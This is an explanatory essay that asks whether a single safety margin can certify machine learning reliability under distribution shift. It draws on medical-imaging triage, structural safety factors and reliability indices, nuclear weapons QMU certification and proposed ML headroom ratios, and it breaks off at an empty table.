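# Can a single safety margin certify machine learning reliability under distribution shift?

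## What would it mean for one number to certify a machine learning system?

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. For example, to build a program that recognises bleeding in brain scans, a developer collects thousands of scans that doctors have labelled and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal parameters until its answers mostly match the labels. The developer then tests the program on labelled scans that were not used in the fitting. The share it gets wrong is the test error. The program may not do as well in use, and the usual reason for doubt is distribution shift, which means that the cases in use differ from the cases in the test.

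A safety margin is the ratio or difference between what a system can withstand and what it will face. Structural engineers have long relied on such ratios, which they call safety factors. The idea is attractive for machine learning too, because a buyer or regulator could conclude from a single number above some threshold that the system is reliable enough, even under distribution shift.

### A hospital and its classifier

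Suppose a hospital wants a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to flag urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them first. The classifier gets 5% of scans wrong in testing, and the hospital will tolerate 10%. The naive safety margin is therefore 10/5 = 2, meaning the error rate could double before it reached the limit.

The figures are invented, but this type of product exists. Section 892.2080 of the US federal regulations (eCFR) describes "radiological computer aided triage and notification software" that notifies clinicians of time-sensitive images, removes no case from the reading queue and runs in parallel with ordinary care. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI device authorizations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed up to December 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology*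 (2026), a company press release about a peer-reviewed count.

Whether a 5% error rate is good enough depends on the use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) calls that rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but notes that critical subsystems in safety engineering have to fail less often than once in a billion. It defines safety as risk below a tolerable level, and what is tolerable is a social decision that changes with the context. A 10% error rate is plausibly tolerable in a triage tool, because radiologists still read every scan, but not in a flight control system.

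Now for the notation. Treat the test scans as independent draws from a probability distribution P, the test distribution, over pairs (X, Y), where X is a scan and Y the correct answer, urgent or not. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on each answer. The risk of a model h on P is its expected loss:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(h(X),Y)]$$

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, risk is the error rate. A hospital that fears a missed bleed more than a false alarm could assign a larger loss to the miss, but this example weights all errors equally. The developer measured the risk on P, but the hospital's patients bear the risk on Q, the distribution of scans that arrive after installation. Both numbers in the naive margin, the 5% and the 10%, are fixed before any patient from Q is scanned.

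### How Q can differ from P

The joint distribution of scans X and outcomes Y factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), where P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes given the scan and P(X|Y) is the distribution of scans given the outcome. The standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor and holding the other fixed.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not P(Y|X). In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) imagine a prostate cancer model developed on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used on images from conventional 1.5-tesla machines, with patients of other ages. They call the change of scanner "acquisition shift" and the change of patients "population shift", whereas Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*,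 count both as covariate shift. The error can rise even though the link from scan to diagnosis is unchanged, because more of the new scans may fall in a region where the model was already inaccurate.

In label shift the classes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. Frequencies can change a great deal. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* gives the number of malignant cases as 36 of 78 in the test data from Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD, which is a range from 26% to over 99%. (The sites differed in other respects too, such as the age of the patients, so this was not label shift alone.)

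Suppose the classifier misses 14% of urgent scans and wrongly flags 4% of the others. If one test scan in ten is urgent, the error is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%, as in the example. In a trauma unit where half the scans are urgent, the same classifier's error is 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 4% = 9%. Urgent scans look the same as before, but the larger share of them has used up nearly all of the margin.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input comes to have a different correct outcome. In an example from Dombrowski and colleagues, a radiologist who would have labelled a patchy clouding of the lungs on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards label it COVID-19. A classifier trained on the old labels still gives the old answer, which is now wrong. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for changes in labelling without explicit assumptions about how the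 labels changed, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift. That ranking is probably best read as a claim about how hard the damage is to repair, since a small change in labels may well reduce accuracy less than a new scanner would.

Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. The breast mass study found all five types in Castro and colleagues' taxonomy relevant to its three sites. One of them, in which the disease itself shows up differently in the body, does not fit neatly into any of the definitions above. Because different kinds of shift need different remedies, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that detecting a shift is not enough. They built a method that distinguishes label shift, covariate shift and mixtures of the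 two without any labels from the new site. It does not cover concept shift, which unlabelled scans cannot reveal if they look the same as before and only their correct reading has changed.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a survey of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% did worse on data from outside their own development setting. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

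### Ranking, watching and certifying

People ask quite different things of a single number, and a number can be good for one job and useless for another.

The least demanding use of a single number is to rank systems. A hospital choosing between two vendors needs to know which product is better, and any scale will do as long as better products score higher on it. Machine learning researchers rank methods this way using benchmarks, which are fixed public test sets. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, accept this use but object to inferring from a benchmark score that a particular model is fit for a particular use. They argue that a benchmark compares methods under artificial conditions, and that once a fixed test set decides who gets a certificate, nobody can rule out that some information about it has leaked into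 training.

A second job for the number is to track one system over time. Its level can mean little, as long as it changes when the system gets worse. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) proposes similar monitoring. A manufacturer had petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software, including triage tools, from review before sale, and the College replied that any exemption should come with a national registry that compares each site's performance with nationwide benchmarks. When the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on generative AI devices, it listed evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards as separate topics.

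Correct answers often arrive late or never when a system is in use, so a monitor may have only the images to work from. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts to poorer images and to patients with several illnesses at once. Performance fell considerably in both cases, and hospitals may not routinely record image quality or whether a patient has several illnesses. *Inference Headroom Ratio* (2026) describes a ratio of an AI system's capacity to the demand on it, which is mainly a monitoring tool that gives early warning before performance drops.

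The third use of the number is to certify a system, which means people rely on it instead of checking further. A false certificate is therefore worse than a wrong ranking, which leaves the hospital with the second-best product, or a false alarm from a monitor, which takes somebody an afternoon to check.

That purpose also explains why people want a single number. A hospital must decide whether to switch the classifier on, and a regulator must decide whether to allow it onto the market, so each eventually has to reduce the evidence to a yes or a no. Managers and the public face the same problem with less time and training. The College reports that small and community practices will have to rely on manufacturers' assurances, as they may lack the means to check a device themselves. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) makes a similar case from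 software, where certificates let users choose components by their certified properties, but adds that existing schemes do not carry over directly to programs built on machine learning. Safety engineers already condense a lot of information into "safety integrity levels", which run from 1 (which could suit a traffic light) to 4 (for an aircraft's flight controls).

Others think a single number leaves out important information. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues evaluated AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They replaced the usual accuracy score with twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown. The US triage rules require pass/fail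 criteria, but they also require enough test cases from important subgroups, with confidence intervals, to characterise performance by type of patient and by imaging equipment.

The two camps may not contradict each other. Twelve metrics describe a system better than one does, but somebody still has to decide whether to install it, and any rule that turns the twelve into a decision serves the same purpose as a single threshold. The narrower disagreement that matters here is about what a threshold can guarantee.

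### The question, stated exactly

A certificate is a justified claim, at a stated confidence level, that risk (here the error rate) stays within a stated limit for every distribution in the shift set, which is the declared collection of deployment distributions that the guarantee covers. For the hospital, the certificate might be that, with 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 10% wherever between 5% and 30% of scans are urgent and the scans in each class look as they did in testing. This claim is clear even if people dispute whether the evidence supports it.

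The shift set is the part people most easily leave out. It can be as small as a single distribution. The guarantees in *Available Guardrails* (2026), a work on systems that may decline to answer, hold only for the certification distribution. This limit can matter even within the work's own data. Requests outside the system's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test mixture, so *Available Guardrails* treats the test mixture as a shifted deployment. Nessler and colleagues also certify against one distribution, but they want it defined precisely enough for an outsider to draw random cases from it. The definition would go down to the specification of the X-ray machine and the positioning of the patient.

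Larger shift sets are possible. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, take all distributions within a distance ρ of P and look for a bound C that covers the worst of them:

$$\text{for all } Q:\ \operatorname{dist}(Q,P)\le\rho \ \Rightarrow\ R_Q(h)\le C(\rho,P)$$

They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they have no cases in common. Since nobody knows P itself, only a sample from it, they also give a version that holds with a confidence level of at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample. The confidence level matters even without any shift. Five errors in 100 scans and 500 errors in 10,000 both give a test error of 5% and a naive margin of 2, but the exact 95% interval around the first extends to about 11%, above the hospital's limit.

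Write L for the limit, S for the shift set and M(h) for the margin, which may be the naive ratio L/R_P(h) or any other single number that one can compute before deployment. The question is then whether there is a threshold t such that, for every model h,

$$M(h)\ge t \ \Rightarrow\ R_Q(h)\le L \ \text{ for every } Q \in S$$

with probability at least 1 − δ when M comes from a sample. The threshold has to be fixed in advance and has to work for every model. If an expert must look at each system and decide what margin would be enough for that one, then it is the expert's judgement that certifies and the number is only part of the file.

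Certification is trivial if S contains only P and the risk on P is known exactly, because the naive margin then certifies with t = 1 by definition. The interesting cases are those where S is larger. The hospital has a margin of 2. It needs to know whether that is enough for the scanners, patients and labelling habits it expects to see, and if not, whether a margin of 3 (a test error of 3.3%) or 10 (a test error of 1%) would be.

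## Why do engineers trust safety factors, and where have they found them wanting?

A bridge designer has to decide how much stronger than necessary to make the bridge, because nobody has measured the loads it will carry and the strength of steel varies from batch to batch. Engineers usually choose this margin with a safety factor, C/D, where C is the structure's capacity and D is the demand on it. A beam that breaks at 150 tonnes and carries 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. The hospital's naive margin of 2 has the same form.

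Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but the earliest known explicit safety factors date from the 1860s, according to the encyclopedia article *Safety Factors*. The article gives five reasons for using them today: loads may be higher than foreseen, materials may be worse, the theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect, there may be unknown failure mechanisms, and people make mistakes in design and calculation. Engineers can measure how much loads and materials vary but not mechanisms they don't know about, and much of the argument about safety factors is about whether one number can cover both.

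### From a factor to a probability

A safety factor ignores how much capacity and demand vary. Suppose they follow independent normal distributions with means of 150 and 100, so that the ratio of the means is 1.5. The structure fails when C is less than D. The difference C − D then also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 50 and a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between that mean and failure:

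$$\beta = \frac{\mu_C-\mu_D}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_D^2}}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here μ stands for a mean, σ for a standard deviation, and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If both standard deviations are 10, β is 50/√200 = 3.54 and the failure probability is about one in 5,000. If they are 30 for capacity and 20 for demand, β is 50/√1300 = 1.39 and the failure probability is about one in twelve. Both structures have a safety factor of 1.5, but the second is about 400 times more likely to fail. To give it the same β as the first, the designer would have to raise its mean capacity to about 227, a safety factor of nearly 2.3.

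*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor. On this view, the safety factor is a statistical distribution because capacity and demand both vary, and no single value of it has engineering significance except as a measure of where the distribution is centred.

That seems too strong for ordinary construction. Write F for the ratio of the means, and V for a standard deviation divided by its mean. The formula for β then becomes:

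$$\beta = \frac{F-1}{\sqrt{F^2V_C^2+V_D^2}}$$

If the two V's are the same for every structure in some class, such as steel beams under office floors, then β depends only on F and rises with it. A single minimum safety factor then sets a maximum probability of failure for the whole class. Engineers can therefore reasonably trust a safety factor where someone has already established the scatter for the class. Applying the same factor to a new material, or to a classifier, isn't justified in this way until someone measures the scatter there too.

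### Four indices for one beam

Real failure conditions are often more complicated than C − D, so engineers approximated. They chose a function g that is negative exactly when the structure fails, replaced it by its tangent at the mean values, and divided the value of g at the means by the standard deviation of the tangent. For independent variables this "first-order" index is:

$$\beta = \frac{g(\mu)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\partial g/\partial x_i)^2\,\sigma_i^2}}$$

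However, many different functions describe the same failure. For example, C − D and ln(C/D) are each negative exactly when C is less than D. The table shows the formula's results for the beam, where C has a mean of 150, D has a mean of 100, and both have a standard deviation of 10.

| Function that is negative at failure | First-order index | Failure probability it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| C − D | 3.54 | 0.0002 |
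| ln(C/D) | 3.37 | 0.0004 |
| C/D − 1 | 2.77 | 0.003 |
| 1 − D/C | 4.16 | 0.00002 |

The beam is the same in every row. For positive loads and strengths, the four functions are negative for exactly the same pairs of C and D, but they curve differently between the mean and the point of failure, so their tangents reach zero in different places. A manufacturer free to choose the formula could therefore get the most favorable result by using the last one.

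Other examples show the same discrepancy. For a case with correlated capacity and demand, Haukaas (2024), in *Invariance Problem*, got reliability indices of 1.15 from the difference, 0.92 from the logarithm and 1.13 from 1 − D/C. In a classroom example from Song's *Topics in Structural Reliability*, dividing the failure function by a positive quantity raises the index from 1.81 to 2.62, which lowers the implied failure probability from 3.5% to 0.44%.

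Hasofer and Lind removed the problem in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). Their index starts from the failure surface, meaning the set of values at which the structure is just on the point of failing, and ignores the formula somebody used to describe it. For the beam, one first rescales each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$u_C = \frac{C-150}{10}, \qquad u_D = \frac{D-100}{10}$$

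The average state of the beam is now at the origin, and the failure surface C = D becomes the straight line u_D − u_C = 5. The Hasofer-Lind index is the shortest distance from the origin to the failure surface, which here is 5/√2 = 3.54. All four functions in the table are zero on this line, so they give the same distance. The nearest point on the line is C = D = 125. For normal variables, this is the most likely way for the beam to fail, with capacity somewhat lower than usual and demand somewhat higher.

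Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, compared the index with exact solutions in test cases that had them, and found it extremely accurate. The index is a real improvement on the older one, but it uses only means, variances and correlations, which do not determine a probability of failure. If C − D is normal, an index of 3.54 means a failure probability of 0.02%. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the best general guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which limits the failure probability to 1/(1 + β²) for an index of β. For the beam, this limit is 7.4%, and some lopsided distributions reach it.

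Lind (1977), in *Formulation of Probabilistic Design*, proposed transforming the variables into independent standard normal ones so that the reliability index gives rigorous bounds on the probability of failure. But the transformation requires the full distributions, including the rare extreme values for which engineers have the least data.

### Why keep the factor at all?

Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors* that engineers still need safety factors alongside probabilistic analysis. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure would achieve, but most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Hansson (2006) had already said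 in *Safe Design* that safe design in general has to cope with such dangers as well as reduce the probabilities that engineers can estimate.

The beam's calculated failure probability of one in 5,000 depends on the engineers understanding how beams fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked a mechanism, and a 50% chance that the beam fails if they have. That adds about 0.5 percentage points to the failure probability, or 25 times the calculated figure. Calculating β more precisely would not reduce this added risk, but spare strength might, though nobody can say by how much.

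This is a good argument for having a safety factor, but a much weaker one for relying on any particular value. Spare strength protects against an unknown mechanism only if the mechanism reduces strength or adds load, and only up to a point. With a factor of 1.5, the beam survives corrosion that takes a quarter of its strength but not a fire that takes half, and extra strength doesn't help if the ground under its supports gives way. Engineers also can't calculate how large a factor would be enough, because they would need to know the mechanism. They have to rely on experience with similar structures, which is less useful the more unusual the new structure is.

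In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell regard safety factor rules as methods for reaching a decision from incomplete data, not as criteria that make the decision right. A rule can therefore be sensible to use without certifying the result. Engineers use the rules partly for their simplicity and partly because they cannot or will not put off the decision.

Engineers seem to consider neither safety factors nor reliability analysis enough alone. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that a Bayesian reliability analysis should in principle account for all the uncertainties, but that engineers still add other safety concepts such as robustness design, which aims to stop local damage from bringing down the whole structure. Toxicologists also use safety factors, for example when they divide a dose that did not harm animals by some number to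 get an acceptable dose for people. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found that engineers and toxicologists had similar problems with their safety factors, but found no sign that the two fields had ever discussed these problems with each other.

### Certifying warheads without exploding them

The closest precedent for certifying a system without a full test comes from nuclear weapons. The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) must still write to the Secretary of Energy every year to say whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. In 2001 the laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to help make these assessments.

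The laboratories divide the operation of a weapon into stages, each with one or more "performance gates". A gate is a quantity that has to fall in some range, usually above a threshold, for the weapon to keep working. The margin M is the distance between the expected value and the threshold, and U is the combined uncertainty in both. The National Research Council's *Overview*, from its 2009 review of the framework, gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 ± 5 volts and a firing system that supplies 150 ± 10 volts. M is then 50 volts, U is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and M/U is 3.3.

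The detonator and the beam both have a safety factor of 1.5. M/U is better than the safety factor because, like β, it accounts for spread.

Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, set out the rule for using the ratio. They were the associate directors for weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos, and their paper had circulated since 2003. Experts draw up a "watch list" of credible ways for the weapon to fail, quantify M and U for every item, and require M/U to exceed 1 throughout. In fact they wanted it to exceed 1 "significantly", a word that their paper left undefined, as GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) pointed out. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

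The framework helped the laboratories see where to direct their effort. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed it in 2004. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, report that most failure modes in the laboratories' briefings had ratios between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratory changed the design to raise it, accepting a small decrease elsewhere in the weapon.

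Congress later asked the US National Research Council to evaluate the method. The Council's 2009 report, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, calls the framework "sound and valuable" (Finding 1-1). The Council thought M/U was most effective for tracking change over time. For example, designers can plot M/U against the age of the gas in a weapon's gas bottle to decide when to replace the bottle.

It makes sense that the ratio M/U works best for tracking one weapon over time. If a laboratory makes the same error in estimating U each year, the level of M/U will be wrong, but a steady fall in it will still be informative. The Council warned that the method might itself change faster than the warheads do, in which case the trend would need correcting. Comparing two different weapons is harder because the errors in U may differ, and Eardley and colleagues advised doing so only with caution.

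But the Council wrote that QMU alone cannot certify a warhead, and that surveillance, statistical testing, ageing experiments, testing to failure and the judgement of experienced designers would always be part of the process. In Finding 1-4, it concluded that a proper assessment needs more information than one or a few M/U ratios, or one or a few probability distributions, can convey by themselves.

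In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a white paper from Sandia, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) insist that QMU is not a number or a set of numbers. They object to basing a decision only on a list of ratios of margin to uncertainty (M/U), because the list doesn't show how the laboratory arrived at each uncertainty. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio even for one gate, partly because it feared that customers such as the Department of Defense would think the method more formal than it was. Livermore did calculate one for a key failure mode, but neither laboratory combined its ratios into an overall figure for the nuclear explosive package. An earlier panel of government advisers, whose report GAO summarises, had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for deriving an overall probability of success from the separate margins.

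### What counts as U?

Much of the difficulty is in the denominator, the uncertainty. The margin, M, is relatively easy to agree on, although conventions differ there too. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty when they define the margin, which for the detonator would give M = 50 − 15 = 35 volts and a ratio of 2.3 instead of 3.3. This is harmless if everyone knows the convention, because a ratio above 0 on their definition is the same condition as a ratio above 1 on the other.

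M/U also depends on how engineers combine the uncertainties. Adding 10 and 5 volts is the cautious choice. If the two errors are independent, engineers customarily take the square root of the sum of their squares, about 11 volts, which raises M/U from 3.3 to 4.5. GAO found that Livermore and Los Alamos were pursuing different approaches to calculating and combining uncertainties, and Livermore admitted that the scientific support for its method was limited.

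In 2009, according to the National Research Council, the laboratories had no universally accepted definition of whether the uncertainty U meant one standard deviation or two. A gate with a ratio of 3 if U is one standard deviation has a ratio of 1.5 if U is two. The laboratories tended to think of U as an outer limit, so that the expected value minus its uncertainty is the lowest credible value, and the threshold plus its uncertainty is the highest credible threshold. If those limits are real, any ratio above 1 guarantees success. But if U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the true threshold has a 16% chance of exceeding its "highest credible" value.

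The Council listed several doubts about such limits. The distributions may have tails, so that values far from the average keep a small but real probability and there is no outer limit to find. Even if a limit exists, it may be hard to show that the estimate of U reaches it. The methods for estimating U also involve approximations and omissions, so U is itself uncertain. The laboratories accepted this last point, which is why they wanted M/U to be well above 1.

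How large the ratio of M to U must be depends heavily on the tails of the distribution. Eardley and colleagues, using their own definition of M, calculate that a ratio above 2 gives more than 99.8% assurance if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and U is its standard deviation. The ratio has to be much larger for a long-tailed distribution such as the Lorentzian. The Lorentzian looks much like the normal curve near the middle, where most of the data would be, but its tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation. If U is instead the half-width of the curve at half its height, a ratio of 2 leaves a failure probability of about 10%, and reaching 99.8% assurance takes a ratio of nearly 160.

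In everyday terms, Eardley and colleagues describe a long tail as the chance that something is "broken". In some fields, such as flight-critical aircraft systems, engineers have made that chance extremely small through conservative design, long experience and redundancy. The parts of a nuclear weapon that only a nuclear explosion can test have no comparable record, so scientists have to estimate the distributions from simulations and judgement.

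The Council was not convinced that dropping M and U and computing the whole distribution for each gate would avoid the trouble. In the presentations it heard, analysts had given every uncertain input a uniform distribution, which treats all values in a range as equally likely, and it was unclear what the shape of the resulting curve meant. The curve's width depended on which inputs the analysts chose to vary, and varying more of them would almost certainly have widened it.

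### Two meanings of 90%

U also mixes aleatory uncertainty, which is variation from device to device, with epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. The Council used two admittedly contrived scenarios to show the difference.

In Scenario A, the designers know the relevant physics very well, but the factory works to loose tolerances. Tests and analysis show that 90% of the devices will work. In Scenario B, the devices are practically identical, so either all will work or none will. The designers are unsure of some property of the materials, and 90% of the plausible values lead to success, so they have 90% confidence that every device will work and 10% that every device will fail.

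In both scenarios, a given device has a 90% chance of working. In Scenario A, using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In Scenario B, adding devices leaves that chance at 90% because they all fail together.

The Council suggested reporting what risk analysts call the probability of frequency. In Scenario A, the frequency of success is almost certainly 0.9. In Scenario B, there is a 90% probability that it is 1 and a 10% probability that it is 0. Pilch and colleagues make the same complaint about M/U, which offers no clear way to separate variability from ignorance. The Council saw no great need to work out where the uncertainty comes from if M is large compared with U, but the distinction may be important if the two are close.

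Hospitals could face either scenario. A classifier that misreads one scan in ten on every scanner resembles Scenario A, and a second, independent reader would catch many of its mistakes. Scenario B is more like a classifier that reads almost every scan correctly but has a 10% chance of being useless on next year's scanner, where a second copy would be useless too. The hospital's certificate (an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence) at least has a separate number for each kind of uncertainty, which a single ratio does not.

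### The part that experts supply

The Council's review found that QMU cannot be reduced to a "black box of mathematical formulas" (Finding 1-5). Designers decide which gates to examine, how far to trust the simulations and how large each uncertainty, U, should be. Livermore officials told GAO that they chose the failure modes by expert judgement because a failure threshold has no single definition. Eardley and colleagues did not want the method to reduce all that judgement to one number on a checklist. In their view, the President needs confidence from the laboratories, and confidence "is not a number like M/U".

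Because so much depends on experts, someone should check how often they are right. Eardley and colleagues asked how many of the nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests had surprised their planners. From informal conversations they guessed about 24, or 2%, and they suggested that a historian with no ties to the weapons programme do a proper count. They compared this with the Space Shuttle. NASA had once put the chance of a fatal crash at one in 100,000, but the actual rate was between 1% and 2%. A crude estimate from the historical record of space launches might have given as much as 10%, which would have been too pessimistic but far closer to the actual rate than NASA's figure.

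M/U ratios cover only the gates that someone has identified, so an overlooked gate does not lower them. The Council found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the gates. Goodwin and Juzaitis call unknown unknowns the most daunting issue, and they propose peer review, outside panels and "red teams" with the power to question everything and do their own work. Eardley and colleagues were less worried. They thought designers as a group understood nearly everything about the design of nuclear weapons at least qualitatively, and they warned that anyone could invoke unknown unknowns to block every option short of new tests. Both positions are defensible for a technology with decades of tests behind it, but the less worried one would be much harder to defend for a new technology.

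The question became pressing when the government proposed the reliable replacement warhead, a new design it wanted to certify without ever exploding one. In its *Summary*, the National Research Council accepts that this is possible in principle if the new design is sufficiently "close" to designs that have been tested. Certification would then draw on the old test data, simulation and a more mature form of QMU. But the Council could not say how close the new design had to be, and it asked the laboratories to look for ways to measure closeness.

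Its technical chapter explains why this is hard. Even when a simulation has matched every experiment so far, it is unclear how to judge whether the next problem resembles the earlier ones, or whether the simulation's error on it will be similar. The Council thought that nobody could judge this without relying heavily on expert opinion. M and U describe how a warhead should perform if the models behind them are right. The laboratories had yet to find a way to measure a separate quantity, how far the warhead has moved from anything that was ever tested.

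## What happens when a capacity-to-demand ratio is defined for machine learning?

Researchers have been trying to define a safety factor for machine learning for about ten years. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) looked for machine learning counterparts to four strategies from safety engineering. One was the safety reserve, which covers both safety factors (ratios) and safety margins (differences). The others were removing the hazard from the design, making failures harmless, and using procedures such as audits and training. Varshney (2016) had already outlined the same scheme in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*.

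To define the reserve, let θ stand for whatever the designer doesn't know about the cases the model will meet, such as the share of urgent scans. R(h, θ) is the risk of the model h if θ is the truth. R*(θ) is the risk of the best model the designer could have built knowing θ. The designer then looks for a model that keeps one of these two quantities small:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

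Both terms are risks, so dividing one by the other makes sense. Unlike a bridge's safety factor, this ratio is better when smaller, and the ideal is 1.

But the ratio compares the model's error with that of the best possible model, not with the error the hospital will tolerate. Suppose the classifier gets 18% of scans wrong on an old portable machine, where even the best model would get 15% wrong. The ratio is only 1.2, yet the error is far above the hospital's limit of 10%. On a new scanner, the classifier might get 2% wrong where the best model would get 0.5% wrong. The ratio is then 4, even though the error is well below the limit.

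Replacing R*(θ) with the hospital's limit L would solve this problem. If the largest value of R(h, θ)/L is at most 1, the error stays within the limit for every θ considered. This is the guarantee a certificate provides, with the range of θ as its shift set. It would still be difficult to determine R(h, θ) for untested values of θ, although proofs can bound it for some kinds of shift. Varshney and Alemzadeh offer their ratio as a goal for designers and report no measurements of it.

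They describe a second ratio, which a developer can measure. It divides the risk of harm for a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, by the risk for everyone else, and they suggest a maximum such as 5/4. If the classifier got 5% of other patients' scans wrong, it could get at most 6.25% of the protected group's scans wrong. This is a reasonable fairness rule for the test distribution, but it is a weak test of reliability under shift, because both error rates could triple in use without changing the ratio.

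*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2019) defines the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in open-world use. Both terms are again in the same unit. Open-world performance is known only after deployment, so this margin cannot inform the decision to deploy. It is also closer to a shortfall than a reserve, because a large difference means the model performs much worse in open-world use than on its training data.

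### Reinertsen's headroom ratio

Reinertsen's inference headroom ratio (IHR), the early-warning ratio mentioned earlier, comes from a 2026 preprint and looks more like the engineer's safety factor:

$$\text{IHR} = \frac{C}{U+K}$$

C is the system's effective capacity for inference, U is the uncertainty of its environment, and K is the load that constraints place on the system. Reinertsen tested the ratio in three simulations.

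The first consisted of 400 trials. A formula calculated accuracy from U and K, and a trial counted as a collapse if accuracy fell below 0.74. Reinertsen then fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the relation between the ratio and the chance of collapse. The curve gives a 50% chance of collapse at a ratio of 1.194, which Reinertsen calls the critical threshold. The transition is sharp, with collapse going from very unlikely at a ratio of 1.45 to nearly certain at 0.90.

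The second simulation added noise to the environment, and the average IHR went up, which is the wrong direction for a warning signal. Reinertsen treats the behaviour at high noise as an artifact, because the simulation clips U and K when noise pushes them towards zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large ratio. For example, a steady demand of 0.85 with a capacity of 1 gives a ratio of 1.18. If demand instead alternates between 0.1 and 1.6, its average is still 0.85, but the ratio alternates between 10 and 0.625 and averages 5.3. An operator watching the average would think the system had become much safer, although it now spends half its time far below the threshold.

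Reinertsen suggests modelling U and K on a log scale, which would keep them above zero and help with the most extreme values. But more spread around the same average demand would still always raise the average ratio. Reinertsen's other proposal, tracking the variance of IHR as a separate signal, seems better. Structural engineers similarly developed the reliability index because the safety factor ignores spread.

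In the third simulation, a controller adjusted C to hold the ratio near a target while conditions drifted. The controller was very simple, with one gain parameter, no memory and no knowledge of how the drift worked. Over 300 runs it cut the collapse rate from 79.4% to 58.7% and the variance of IHR by 70.4%. The fall in the collapse rate is 20.7 percentage points, or 26.1% of the original rate. (The preprint's summary of the results wrongly gives it as 26.1 percentage points.)

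Even with the controller, the collapse rate stayed above one half. In one run that Reinertsen examined more closely, the controller had raised C to its maximum of 1.80 by the end. Reinertsen concludes that no controller can keep up with unlimited stress, and that operators would also need slower remedies such as updating the model or reducing the load.

None of this involved a real model. Reinertsen chose the values of C, U and K, and calculated "accuracy" from a formula. The preprint offers the ratio as a diagnostic that would complement existing measures of performance, drift and uncertainty, and does not claim that it is a certificate.

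### One ratio, three risks

Even so, it is worth asking whether the ratio could certify anything in the simulated world, where everything is known. The accuracy formula from the first simulation is:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.96 - 0.22U - 0.18K - 0.28UK + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.015. If it is normally distributed, U and K determine the probability of collapse. The table shows three systems, each with C = 1 and a total demand of 0.85.

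| U | K | IHR | Average accuracy | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
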